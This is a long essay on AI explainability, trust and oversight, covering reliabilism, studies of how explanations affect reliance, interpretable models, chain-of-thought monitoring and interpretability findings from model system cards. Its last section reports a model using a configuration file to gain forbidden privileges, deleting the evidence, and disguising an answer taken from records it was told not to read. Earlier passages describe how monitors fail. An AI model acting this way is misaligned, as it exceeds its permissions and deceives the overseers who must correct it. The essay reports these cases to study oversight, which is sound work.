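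### Medicines and other reliable processes

Medicine also provides the best counterexamples to the cautious claim that somebody must understand how a thing works before we can trust it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for more than half a century, and how it does so remains uncertain. Nobody could explain these drugs as engineers can explain the pacemaker, yet doctors had good reason to rely on them. Some writers on medical AI infer that preferring simpler, less accurate models would lead to deaths, and *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* quotes their description of this preference as a "lethal prejudice".

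*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* answers that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, which gives designers a reason to build the interpretable one. This is a good point about adoption, since an accurate system can't help patients if doctors refuse to use it, but it doesn't show that the doctors' preference is justified.

The analogy has a more serious limit. Regulators license a drug for particular conditions after trials on patients who have them, and the molecule stays the same afterwards. A diagnostic model that reads one kind of scan is fairly similar to such a drug, but a general system is more like a drug that a company sells for every disease and reformulates each month. The history of aspirin therefore supports using an unexplained system for the tasks on which people have tested it, but gives little support for using it on others.

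The analogy holds for AlphaFold 2, an AI model that predicts the shapes of proteins. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, and comparisons with data indicate that a high fraction of them are very accurate. Beisbart thinks this record justifies believing the model's next prediction.

Philosophers have a general account of why a record like that can be enough. According to Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs in the relevant circumstances. The believer does not have to know how the process works. People had good reason to believe what they saw long before anyone understood the eye. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this idea to computer simulations, which are often too complex for anyone to follow, and call their version computational reliabilism. They discuss four sources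 of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- verification and validation, which check that the program does what its designers specified and that its results match the world
- robustness analysis, which examines whether the results hold up when the assumptions change
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- experts' knowledge of the subject and of simulation

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the position to algorithms in general. Its example is an algorithm that classifies suspects as criminals or non-criminals. If justification comes from access to an algorithm's inner workings, someone with that access would be justified in believing the verdict. *Beyond transparency* holds that a reliabilist would instead examine the methods, measurements and expertise behind the algorithm, find it unreliable, and reject the verdict. A defender of transparency might reply that properly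 examining the workings should expose a bad rule, but the example does show that reasoning a person can follow may still be unsound.

Computational reliabilism fits learned procedures less well than it fits simulations. The designers of a simulation choose its equations, so they can verify the program against them. Nobody wrote a specification for what the planner has learned, so much less can be verified. *Beyond transparency* also counts an algorithm as reliable if its outputs are true most of the time, a standard far too low for keeping aircraft apart. Goldman's phrase "relevant circumstances" raises the problem of untested situations again.

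Even the reliabilists do not think people should follow a reliable system unconditionally. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) says that reliability gives a person "defeasible reasons" to use a system's outputs, which further evidence can overturn. Durán and Jongsma made a similar point about medicine in 2021. According to the summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, they held that a reliable system gives doctors grounds to believe its recommendation, but that they need to assess it further before acting, because reliability is only one part of trustworthiness.

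### Whether people hold machines to a double standard

Airports trust air traffic controllers even though controllers cannot fully explain their own decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that demands to expose the inner workings of AI hold it to a standard that no human meets. People who decide on loans or parole rely heavily on hunches and first impressions. They can give reasons when asked, but they are often wrong about what influenced them and make up a justification afterwards. A lender may sincerely cite an applicant's income as the reason for approving a loan when the applicant's smart suit made the difference.

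Zerilli and colleagues think machines should give the kind of explanation that people give each other. Such explanations typically mention a few decisive factors and make sense of an action in terms of beliefs and aims. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance. Zerilli and colleagues think a longer, more technical account would usually be less useful to the person affected.

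There is also psychological evidence for the double standard. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Bonezzi and colleagues think people worry less about human decisions because they mistakenly believe they understand how humans make them.

However, explaining a system's behavior by its beliefs and aims has limited use when something breaks. Such an explanation might be that Pomerleau's vehicle swerved at the bridge because it believed the road turned. That might satisfy a passenger, but it would not have told Pomerleau what to fix, because it leaves out the system's reliance on roadside grass.

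Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that humans and machines may be equally opaque but denies that they deserve equal treatment. Hill thinks their treatment should depend on how stable, uniform and safe their hidden processes are. Human minds evolved slowly in similar environments, so people have a good idea of what other people will and won't do. Opaque AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and pursue different goals. In an example Hill borrows from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI system might turn the universe into paper clips as a strange way of following its instructions, which no human decision-maker would do. Hill's less exotic example is a system that discriminates in ways that humans never have and that nobody knows to look for. Hill applies the same standard to humans, and would not entrust decisions to people who were as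 varied and changeable as AI systems.

Institutions add to what people know about human experts. An air traffic controller has completed training and passed examinations, may lose a licence or face a court after a serious mistake, and makes the kinds of errors that supervisors have seen for decades. Airports plan shifts around tiredness and distraction. A new AI system has no comparable history and does not risk losing a career if it makes a mistake.

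Copies of one model also fail together, which follows from the determinism that Shen describes. Suppose the same unusual runway closure hits 100 airports on one day, and each airport's human controller has an independent 1% chance of mishandling it. On average one airport will mishandle it, and the chance that more than five will is below one in a thousand. Now suppose all 100 airports run the same planner, and there is a 1% chance that its learned procedure mishandles this closure. The average is still one airport, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail. Determinism also lets engineers replay a failure exactly and send one repair to every airport, which nobody can do with human controllers.

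These differences justify asking for more evidence about machines than about people, but they do not show that the evidence must be an explanation. A law could make the supplier liable, and airports could buy planners from different companies so that one flaw would not affect them all. Hill calls for transparency because opaque processes are dangerous, but does not compare transparency with such measures. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026) locates trust in relationships with the people and institutions behind a system, and treats explainability as necessary for trust but not sufficient.

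### When explanation fails between ideal parties

Even a willing and honest expert may be unable to explain something in the time available. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) shows this with a mathematical model. It represents the explainer's knowledge as a network of *N* concepts. The listener shares *K* of them, but not the one that needs explaining. The explainer must find a shared concept and build a path from it to the new one. For instance, a doctor puzzled by a model that combines many decision trees might understand it at once if someone compared it to getting several second opinions, but an engineer who starts with the mathematics may never think of that comparison.

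Truong and colleagues remove the usual obstacles. Both sides are honest and want the explanation to succeed, communication is perfect, and the listener accepts any valid path, however long. The explainer can also move from any concept to any other. But neither side knows in advance which concepts they share, so the explainer has to try them one after another. The expected number of tries is:

*N* / (*K* + 1)

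If an explainer has 300 concepts and the listener shares 99 of them, the explainer needs three tries on average to find a shared one. If the listener shares only nine, it takes 30. When the amount of shared knowledge is fixed, the search takes longer the more the explainer knows. This is discouraging for systems that have to explain themselves to users who know far less than they do.

Each try also takes time, and each failure is evidence that the two sides have less in common than they hoped. Suppose every possible amount of overlap seems equally likely at first. The first try then has a one-in-two chance of success. After one failure the chance is about one in three, and after eight it is one in ten. If the time spent on a try is worth a tenth as much as the explanation, giving up at that point is rational, even though a shared concept may exist.

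Truong and colleagues conclude that trust may always be necessary as a substitute for explanation, and they suggest that AI systems earn it through verifiable track records in particular fields. They consider trust an inferior substitute because someone who accepts a result on trust cannot adapt it or pass it on with understanding. They also warn that a language model can gain trust with a fluent but spurious explanation and so reduce the demand for real ones.

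Their result applies best to short encounters, such as when a controller has two minutes to decide whether to accept a plan. It is less persuasive for a safety review, because in the model each person's knowledge is fixed and the explainer searches without guidance, whereas reviewers can spend months learning new concepts and can say what they already know. The result supports the view that most users will have to rely on someone else's judgement, but it leaves open whether the people they rely on must understand the system.

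### What explanations do to reliance

People can rely on a machine too much or too little, and Shen gives an accident for each. The pilots of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 kept relying on the autopilot after an altimeter had failed. The captain of the *Costa Concordia* departed from the computer's route and struck a reef. A good explanation should therefore make people more likely to accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. An explanation that makes people more likely to accept both persuades them without helping them tell right outputs from wrong ones.

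Two papers from 2021 made researchers doubt that explanations meet this standard. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people were less able to correct a model's mistakes when the model was interpretable, which Shen takes as a sign of false comfort. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people agree more with an AI system whether it was right or wrong, as Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recount in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*.

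Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, measured the average effect more precisely than earlier work by pooling experiments from 27 articles in which people chose between fixed options. Across 4,589 participants, those who had AI advice with explanations did better than those who had no help, but most of that benefit came from the advice. Across 7,706 participants, those given advice with explanations did only slightly better than those given advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains from explanations, so the true effect may be smaller still. The type of explanation, such as a list of important factors or a set of similar cases, made no significant difference.

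An average gain could hide opposite effects on right and wrong advice, and some experiments separate the two. Palod and colleagues recruited high-school graduates online and showed each of them eight hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers by the language model DeepSeek R1. Four answers were right and four were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but generally not enough to solve the problems, and they earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups:

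| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Judgements correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 61% | 47% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 45% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 48% | 56% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 42% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% | 60% |

The rejection rates can be calculated from the other two columns because half of the answers were wrong. The full reasoning made people much more willing to accept right answers but no better at catching wrong ones. Only the arguments on both sides raised the rejection rate by more than about a point. That rise was six points, which could easily be chance with about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each group.

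Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, but their results are more favorable to explanations than that. False trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47%, compared with 41% to 44% in the other groups. They suggest that people who saw only the answer knew too little to judge it.

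*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern with an AI adviser that drew on several kinds of data. People followed correct advice 69.9% of the time without explanations and 74.6% of the time with explanations in ordinary language. When the advice was wrong, they overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against treating the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. If an adviser is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often will improve their results.

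*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations by a language model increased people's reliance on its predictions but did not make their decisions more accurate or their confidence better matched to their accuracy. People who saw only the prediction already relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong. Fewer people beat the AI's accuracy after reading persuasive explanations than after seeing a neutral explanation or none.

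A tool for checking an AI's work can raise people's confidence more than their accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface for people who check the work of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. It measured effects in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within them. The interface had no clear effect on accuracy (*g* = 0.18) but made people more confident (*g* = 0.56), most of all when they had judged a wrong output to be right (*g* = 0.85). Overseers who are confident in a wrong judgment are less likely to ask for a second check.

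Surveys of users' trust are a poor guide to whether that trust is warranted. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, analysed 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. That correlation could arise whether or not the extra trust was warranted. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations more (*r* = 0.26) and the underlying evidence less (*r* = −0.29). One participant who distrusted the system "had to check what it claimed". These correlations are weak and do not show whether the trust came first, but they suggest that some people read an explanation instead of checking the evidence.

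Studies of clinicians are more favourable to explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that diagnostic performance improved in 23 of the 34 studies that measured effects on decisions. In one, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% with explanations that showed similar examples. In another, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% when clinicians had AI assistance that included explanations, so much of the rise may be due to the assistance rather than the explanations. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate.

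*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* helps reconcile the two bodies of evidence. Explanations often increased clinicians' trust in highly effective systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, although the benefit was not universal. Yet clinicians often could not tell a correct recommendation from an incorrect one. So an explanation may help people decide whether to use a system at all, which is the central question for warranted trust, but still be a poor guide to whether a particular output is right.

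In nearly all of these experiments, people got a short explanation and had to decide quickly. The results are good evidence about a controller who reads the planner's reasons before accepting a landing order, but much weaker evidence about an engineer who spends weeks tracing a fault, as Pomerleau did, and can run new trials to check each idea.

Users may also do better when they have something to check or a chance to learn. Palod and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues, who found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) attributes an earlier meta-analysis's finding, that people working with AI did no better on average than whichever of the two did better alone, to insufficient attention to human learning.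 A controller who sees every day how the planner's proposals turn out has a chance to learn that a participant in a 20-minute experiment lacks.

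## Whether an explanation is true of the procedure

Suppose a controller reads an explanation from the arrival system's language model that Flight 212 lands first because it is low on fuel. If the planner never used the fuel figure, the controller will have a false belief about how the planner chose the order, even if the explanation sounds sensible. An explanation supports oversight only if it accurately describes the system's procedure, so somebody has to check it against that procedure.

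### Testing an explanation by intervention

The usual check is to change the factor given as the reason, keep everything else the same, and see whether the output changes as predicted. An engineer could give Flight 212 full tanks and run the planner again. If the flight still lands first, low fuel was probably not the reason, unless the flight was also the closest to the runway and either low fuel or closeness alone could have put it first. The engineer therefore also needs to try cases in which only fuel should make the difference.

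An explanation can match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produces them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of models that predict whether someone leaving prison will be arrested again, most of which use age and criminal history but not race. Race is correlated with both in the data, so an analyst could imitate such a model fairly well with a rule about race, and then wrongly report that the model predicts arrest because a person is black. Rudin criticises the news organisation ProPublica for drawing this kind of conclusion about COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US courts. Anyone able to run such a model could expose the mistake by changing only the race on a record and seeing that the prediction stays the same.

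Some explanations predict too little to test. Heat maps that show which parts of a picture a network relied on are a common example. Rudin shows two heat maps for one photograph of a dog. One gives the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", but they look almost identical.

Researchers can also intervene inside a network, as Anthropic's did when they swapped Texas for California. Working inside a network takes care, as *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows. The researchers had DeepSeek-14B, an openly available language model, look for security flaws in 200 pieces of code. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to detect whether the model's written reasoning contained certain steps, such as identifying a flaw. The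 probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These scores don't prove that the reasoning reflected the computation, because the researchers recorded the activity while the model reread its own text, and classifiers that saw only the text did about as well. The probes may have detected only the text the model was reading.

The researchers therefore held the activity pattern for "identifies a flaw" at its average value and had the model analyse 59 pieces of code again. Its verdict changed in 15 cases. Doing the same to each of five random patterns changed between 5 and 11 verdicts, so the chosen pattern had some special influence, but much less than the 15 changes alone suggest. The statistical evidence for this special influence is borderline (*p* = 0.051).

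### Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes

Rudin thinks people should stop explaining black boxes after the fact when the stakes are high. She uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. If the imitation always agreed with the black box, nobody would need the black box. If it agrees 90% of the time, it is wrong about the black box's decision for one person in ten, and a judge reading it can't tell whether the prisoner in front of them is one of those people.

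This is a good argument against using approximate imitations to justify individual decisions. It is weaker against explanations that do not try to imitate the whole model. The explanation that Pomerleau's network relied on roadside grass was true and showed him what to repair, even though nobody could calculate a steering angle from it. Similarly, an engineer who establishes that the separation checker never receives the predictor's estimates knows something important about the arrival system without a replica of it.

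Rudin's alternative is to use interpretable models from the start. Many people assume that this costs accuracy. She replies that it usually doesn't when the data come as a table with meaningful columns, such as age or income. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet on data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules did about as well. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
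- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

An algorithm called CORELS found the list by searching for the one that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + *λ* · (number of rules)

With *λ* = 0.01, each rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point. Short lists also give clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake.

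However, matching COMPAS does not show that simple rules can replace an opaque learned procedure, because COMPAS is secret rather than opaque. By Rudin's own account, experts designed it without machine learning, and its documentation suggests that people could follow it if its owner published it. A 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO is better evidence. The organisers asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it, but the black boxes were no more accurate than interpretable models.

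### Many equally good models

Rudin explains such results with the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose accuracy on a data set is close to the best that anyone has achieved. Because data are limited, many different models may fit them almost equally well. If the set is large and varied, some of its members probably behave much like a simple model, which would then be accurate enough to belong to the set too.

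Noise makes the Rashomon set larger. Suppose the best possible model predicts loan defaults correctly 70% of the time, because the rest depends on illness and luck. A test on 10,000 borrowers measures a model's accuracy only to within about 0.9 percentage points, so it can't establish that a complicated model scoring 70.3% is better than a simple one scoring 70%. Rudin offered the argument in 2018 as a theory about what probably happens. In an interview with AIhub, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), she says that she and her collaborators have since proved, under very general conditions, that simple models perform as well as complex ones when the data are noisy. Wharton's *Simpler Machine Learning Models for a Complicated World*, the abstract of a talk, also links large Rashomon sets to problems with uncertain outcomes.

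The approach has had some success with images. Rudin describes a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph, such as the head or the throat, with parts of training photographs and adding up the similarities. It is about as accurate as the ordinary network it was derived from. *Many Near-Optimal Interpretable Models for High-Stakes Machine Learning Deployment and Discovery*, a thesis from Duke University, reports near state-of-the-art predictions of breast cancer from a simple measure of asymmetry between the breasts, and a method for producing large sets of accurate, interpretable image classifiers. But "interpretable" means less for the bird network than for the three rules, because a person can see which sparrow's head the network matched, but an ordinary deep network still computes the similarity.

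Neither argument extends much further towards general systems. The next word in a text is uncertain too, but developers train language models on so much text that the complex models clearly do better. Suzuki and Wang (2026) point out in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that text generation did not perform well enough until there were large language models. In the arrival system, the arrival-time predictor is the best candidate for a simple replacement, because it works from a table of past flights and its results depend partly on wind and chance. There is no comparable reason to expect a simple replacement for the language model.

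Rudin's present view is consistent with this. She told AIhub that nobody yet knows how to make large language models interpretable, because it is unclear what "interpretable" would mean for them. She accepts black boxes where mistakes matter little, and where a person can correct the output, as when software outlines an organ on a medical scan. Elsewhere she prefers not to deploy anything she doesn't understand. Even in 2018, the strictest rule she considered would have banned a black box only where an equally accurate interpretable model existed.

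### The 2026 impossibility theorem

Suzuki and Wang prove that four conditions cannot all hold at once: a complex environment, good performance, an explanation that people can understand, and complete faithfulness. They define each condition precisely for a system that assigns a probability *Q*(*y*|*x*) to each possible output *y* given an input *x*.

- The complexity of the environment is *C*(*y*|*x*), the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces the right output when given the input. Mathematicians call this conditional Kolmogorov complexity.
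- Performance is −log *Q*(*y*|*x*), which is small when the system gives the right output a high probability.
- An explanation *e* is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every output as precisely as anyone likes.
- An understandable explanation must at least be short. Its length is |*e*| characters, each of which takes up at most *L* bits.

The theorem states that, for every system, input and output,

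−log *Q*(*y*|*x*) + *L*|*e*| + 2 log(*L*|*e*| + 1) ≥ *C*(*y*|*x*) + *c*

where *c* is a constant that does not depend on the system, the input or the output. The same inequality holds on average over all the inputs and outputs that the system meets.

The proof uses the explanation to compress the right output. Anyone with a completely faithful explanation can calculate the probability of every output. A standard coding method then gives likelier outputs shorter codes, with about −log *Q*(*y*|*x*) bits for an output *y*. The explanation, the code and a fixed decoder together form a program that produces the right output from the input. By definition, no such program can be shorter than *C*(*y*|*x*). The smaller logarithmic term accounts for the bits that mark where one part of the program ends and the next begins.

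For a single short answer, the theorem requires very little. A program can always print the answer, so *C*(*y*|*x*) is never much greater than the answer's length. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to order 20 aircraft, but specifying one takes only 61 bits, or nine characters. So the theorem doesn't rule out a short, completely faithful explanation of this morning's landing order.

The demand becomes serious when one explanation has to cover many answers. A system that has memorised the birthdays of a million people, for example, gives a million answers, which we can treat as one long output. If the dates follow no pattern, each takes about 8.5 bits to specify, so the shortest program that produces them all is about 8.5 million bits long. If the system is almost certain of every date, its performance term is near zero, so a completely faithful explanation must supply nearly all of those bits,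 or about 1.2 million characters, which in effect means listing the birthdays.

A record of a million coin tosses has no short program either, but even the best model can only give each result a probability of one half. The performance term accounts for the whole million bits, so the explanation can be as short as "heads and tails are equally likely". The arrest and loan predictions Rudin discusses are more like the coin tosses than the birthdays, so a simple model can do well and serve as its own complete explanation. The theorem and her argument are compatible, and both depend on how much of the difficulty is noise and how much is detail that a good model has to store.

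Every model has one completely faithful explanation, its own code and weights. Suzuki and Wang use this to show why an explanation's length matters. A small language model with seven billion weights, compressed to four bits each, takes up 28 billion bits. They estimate that someone reading day and night would get through about four billion bits a year, so reading the weights once would take about seven years.

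A short explanation can still be true if it is incomplete. "The system looks up the name in a memorised list" accurately describes the birthday system, although nobody could work out a single date from it. Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, and that regulators should assume every explanation is incomplete. They leave measuring partial faithfulness to future work, so their theorem does not limit how good a partial explanation can be. Nobody can use the theorem to calculate the minimum length of a complete explanation for a real system either, because the complexity of a real environment is practically impossible to compute.

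### The chain of thought as a self-explanation

A language model's chain of thought is a ready-made partial explanation, but even a plausible one can leave out or misrepresent what led the model to its answer, as Claude's account of carrying the 1 did. Yet according to Li and colleagues, Barez and colleagues found in 2025 that about a quarter of the recent papers on chain of thought that they surveyed treated it as making models interpretable.

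Whether a model's chain of thought is faithful may depend on the task. Emmons and colleagues (2025) distinguish a chain of thought that rationalises an answer from one that is part of the computation. If a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, the text has to contain some of the computation. Researchers can test this by editing the text or cutting it short and seeing whether the answer changes.

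Emmons and colleagues argue that catching bad behaviour depends on whether a monitor, which may be a person or another model, can use a model's chain of thought. Li and colleagues call a behaviour monitorable if a given kind of monitor detects it more accurately than a simple baseline in cases the monitor hasn't seen. Monitorability is separate from faithfulness, because an incomplete chain of thought may still mention the one fact the monitor needs. It's also possible for a perfectly faithful chain of thought to be too technical for the monitor to judge.

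In their security study, a monitor failed for the second kind of reason. A jury of three OpenAI models graded DeepSeek-14B's analyses as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jurors had the code, the chain of thought, the final answer and a reference answer, so their grades did not have to depend on the chain of thought being faithful. On 59 new cases they gave the right grade 42% of the time, whereas grading every analysis "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Across three models' analyses, they graded only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones as incorrect.

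In one case, DeepSeek-14B claimed that null characters hidden in some text would make a program reserve too little memory for a copy. All the jurors accepted this. Two human reviewers rejected it, because the copying functions stop at the same null character as the function that measures the text. The humans also disagreed with each other on some grades. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.56 with each other, but the jury scored only about 0.15 with either of them. Stricter instructions made the jury reject nearly everything.

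In a second study, the monitor succeeded but the researchers could not find the mechanism. They gave DeepSeek-14B four versions of each of 398 multiple-choice questions. One version added a false hint that an expert endorsed a particular wrong answer, and the model chose that answer 112 times. In 48 of those cases, it had answered correctly without the hint. A monitor that was also given the correct answer made no mistakes in separating 11 cases where the hint had swayed the model from 11 where it had not.

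The researchers then tried to locate the hint's influence inside the model. They copied internal activity from the plain version of a question into the hinted version and measured how far this restored the original preference:

*R* = (*m*_patched − *m*_hinted) / (*m*_plain − *m*_hinted)

*m* is the margin by which the model favours the correct answer over the hinted one. If *R* is 1, copying the activity completely removes the hint's effect, and if *R* is 0, the effect is unchanged. Seven tests of this kind failed to find a compact site that controlled the hint's effect. The influence may be spread widely through the network, or these methods may be too weak to find it. About 73% of the chains of thought mentioned the expert, but that doesn't show they described the expert's influence correctly.

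These studies are good evidence that faithfulness and monitorability need separate tests, but much weaker evidence about how useful it is to read a chain of thought. In the second study, a rule that looked only at the final answer did as well as the monitor, so the reasoning added nothing. In the first, the jury had to judge difficult technical work, which is a different task from noticing that a model has written down a plan to cheat. The jurors were also older models, and Li and colleagues expect newer ones such as GPT-6 to do better. Even a better monitor may not see the full reasoning, because some providers release only a summary. The summary may omit the hesitations and corrections that a monitor needs and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

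### Grading the methods

Researchers often use a few well-chosen examples to support a claim that an explanation method works. Li and colleagues would require anyone making a claim about a chain of thought to list each link the claim depends on, from the model's computation to the monitor's verdict, and to mark each as supported, unsupported or assumed. Their second study would justify using the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases, but not telling students that the chain of thought shows how the model reached its answer.

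Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, propose five tiers for grading interpretation methods. The first requires an accurate model and an explanation that is faithful to it and relevant to its users. The second requires independent experts to be able to check the explanations efficiently. The third requires explanations to stay stable under small changes and to mean the same thing to everyone involved. The fourth requires the method to work on dozens of varied tasks, and the fifth requires it to lead to new predictions that experiments confirm.

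They grade four methods. Iterative random forests find combinations of factors that recur across many decision trees. CD-T traces how parts of a language model contribute to its output, and SPEX hides combinations of words to find which words matter together. GCT uses a model of brain activity to predict which ideas activate a brain region, then scans people as they take in stories written to test the prediction.

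| Tier | Iterative random forests | CD-T | SPEX | GCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundations | Robust | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 2. Expert checking | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 3. Stable meaning | Robust | Partial | Not addressed | Partial |
| 4. Range of tasks | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 5. Confirmed predictions | Robust | Not addressed | Not addressed | Robust |

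The table is not an independent ranking, because Yu helped to develop all four methods and the two authors say that their work on iterative random forests inspired the tiers. But if the marks are biased, they probably favour the methods, which makes the low marks for CD-T and SPEX more credible. CD-T identifies parts of a network that matter to a cancer grade, but it is unclear whether doctors can consistently translate those parts into medical reasons.

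The top tier also tests whether an explanation is true of the world, which is different from whether it is faithful to the model. In a study of an inherited heart disease, laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five genes and gene combinations identified by iterative random forests. That is impressive evidence that the explanation was true of the disease, but an overseer needs to know whether an explanation is true of the model that makes the predictions. For the sequence planner, a comparable success would be using an explanation to predict a failure that nobody had seen, then producing that failure in a simulator.

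## What reading the internals of frontier models has added to oversight

Anthropic examines the internal activity of its most capable models as part of judging their safety, and publishes some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Two of the 2026 cards give enough detail to compare the internal findings with what testers could see from outside. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, covers a model that Anthropic withheld from general release, largely because it was so good at hacking. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, covers two versions of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards and is open only to approved partners.

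### From activations to named features

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. In a language model, each layer produces a list for every token (a word or part of a word). The numbers have no labels, so researchers need tools to work out what they stand for.

A probe tests for one concept that the researcher chose in advance. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the arrival system's sequence planner represents a closed runway, and suppose one layer has only three activations. The engineer runs the planner on many situations with a closed runway, and the activations average (2, 5, 1). In matching situations with an open runway, they average (2, 1, 3). Subtracting the second list from the first gives the direction (0, 4, −2).

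To score a new situation, the engineer multiplies each activation by the matching number in the direction and adds the results. The closed-runway average scores 18 and the open-runway average scores −2, so a sensible threshold is 8, halfway between them. A situation with activations (3, 4, 1) scores 14, which counts as a closure. But the direction captures anything that differs between the two sets of examples, so if traffic happened to be heavier in the closed-runway examples, it may detect traffic instead of closures.

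A sparse autoencoder does not require anyone to choose the concept first. Networks can represent more concepts than they have activations, because each concept can be a pattern spread over many activations and the patterns can overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them. In a standard version, it takes the activations *a* and computes

*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*a* + *b*₁)

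*â* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list *f* is much longer than *a*, and each of its entries is called a feature. The list *â* is an attempt to rebuild the original activations from the features. Training adjusts the weights *W* and constants *b* to minimise

|*a* − *â*|² + *λ* · (sum of the entries of *f*)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second pushes most features to zero, so the autoencoder has to rebuild each list of activations from a few features.

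The features this process produces have no names. To name one, researchers look at the passages that activate it most strongly and at the words it makes the model more likely to produce. If the passages are all about people hiding what they have done, researchers may call the feature "concealment". The name is a hypothesis that further passages could overturn.

Anthropic also uses an activation verbaliser, a language model trained to turn the activations at one token into a description in ordinary language. The descriptions are easy to read but sometimes contain made-up details. Anthropic therefore gives most weight to concepts that recur in the descriptions, especially across several tokens.

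Steering tests whether a direction or feature affects behaviour. The researcher adds a multiple of its direction *v* to the activations while the model is running:

*a*′ = *a* + *αv*

A positive *α* amplifies the concept and a negative one suppresses it. If the engineer adds the closed-runway direction while the runway is open, and the planner starts diverting aircraft, the direction has some influence on the plan. But any disturbance might change a plan, so the engineer should also try unrelated directions. One of Anthropic's controls is the difference between the activations for "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station".

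### Rule-breaking and concealment

Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model at the time on almost every measure, but also probably its riskiest, because a more capable model does more damage when it goes wrong. The company recorded a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In a handful of cases, an earlier version broke a rule and then hid the evidence.

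In one of these, the model needed to edit files that it had no permission to change. It found a way to run code with higher privileges by inserting it into a configuration file, and it designed the code to delete itself afterwards. The model wrote in a code comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean, which is a plausible engineering reason. But features that researchers had associated with strategic manipulation and concealment were active, and the verbaliser's output included the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection". Without these readings, overseers would still have known about the forbidden edit and could have seen that the model called its method "sneaky", but they would have had much less reason to reject the innocent explanation for the deletion.

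The readings added less in another case. The model had instructions not to read certain database records, but it wrote too broad a search query and the answer to its task appeared in the results. It submitted that answer with a wider margin of error than it needed. It wrote in its chain of thought that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so anyone who read the text would have discovered the cover-up. The readings did show that no worrying features were active when the model wrote the query, which suggests that the original breach was an accident. Overseers might otherwise have suspected that it was deliberate.

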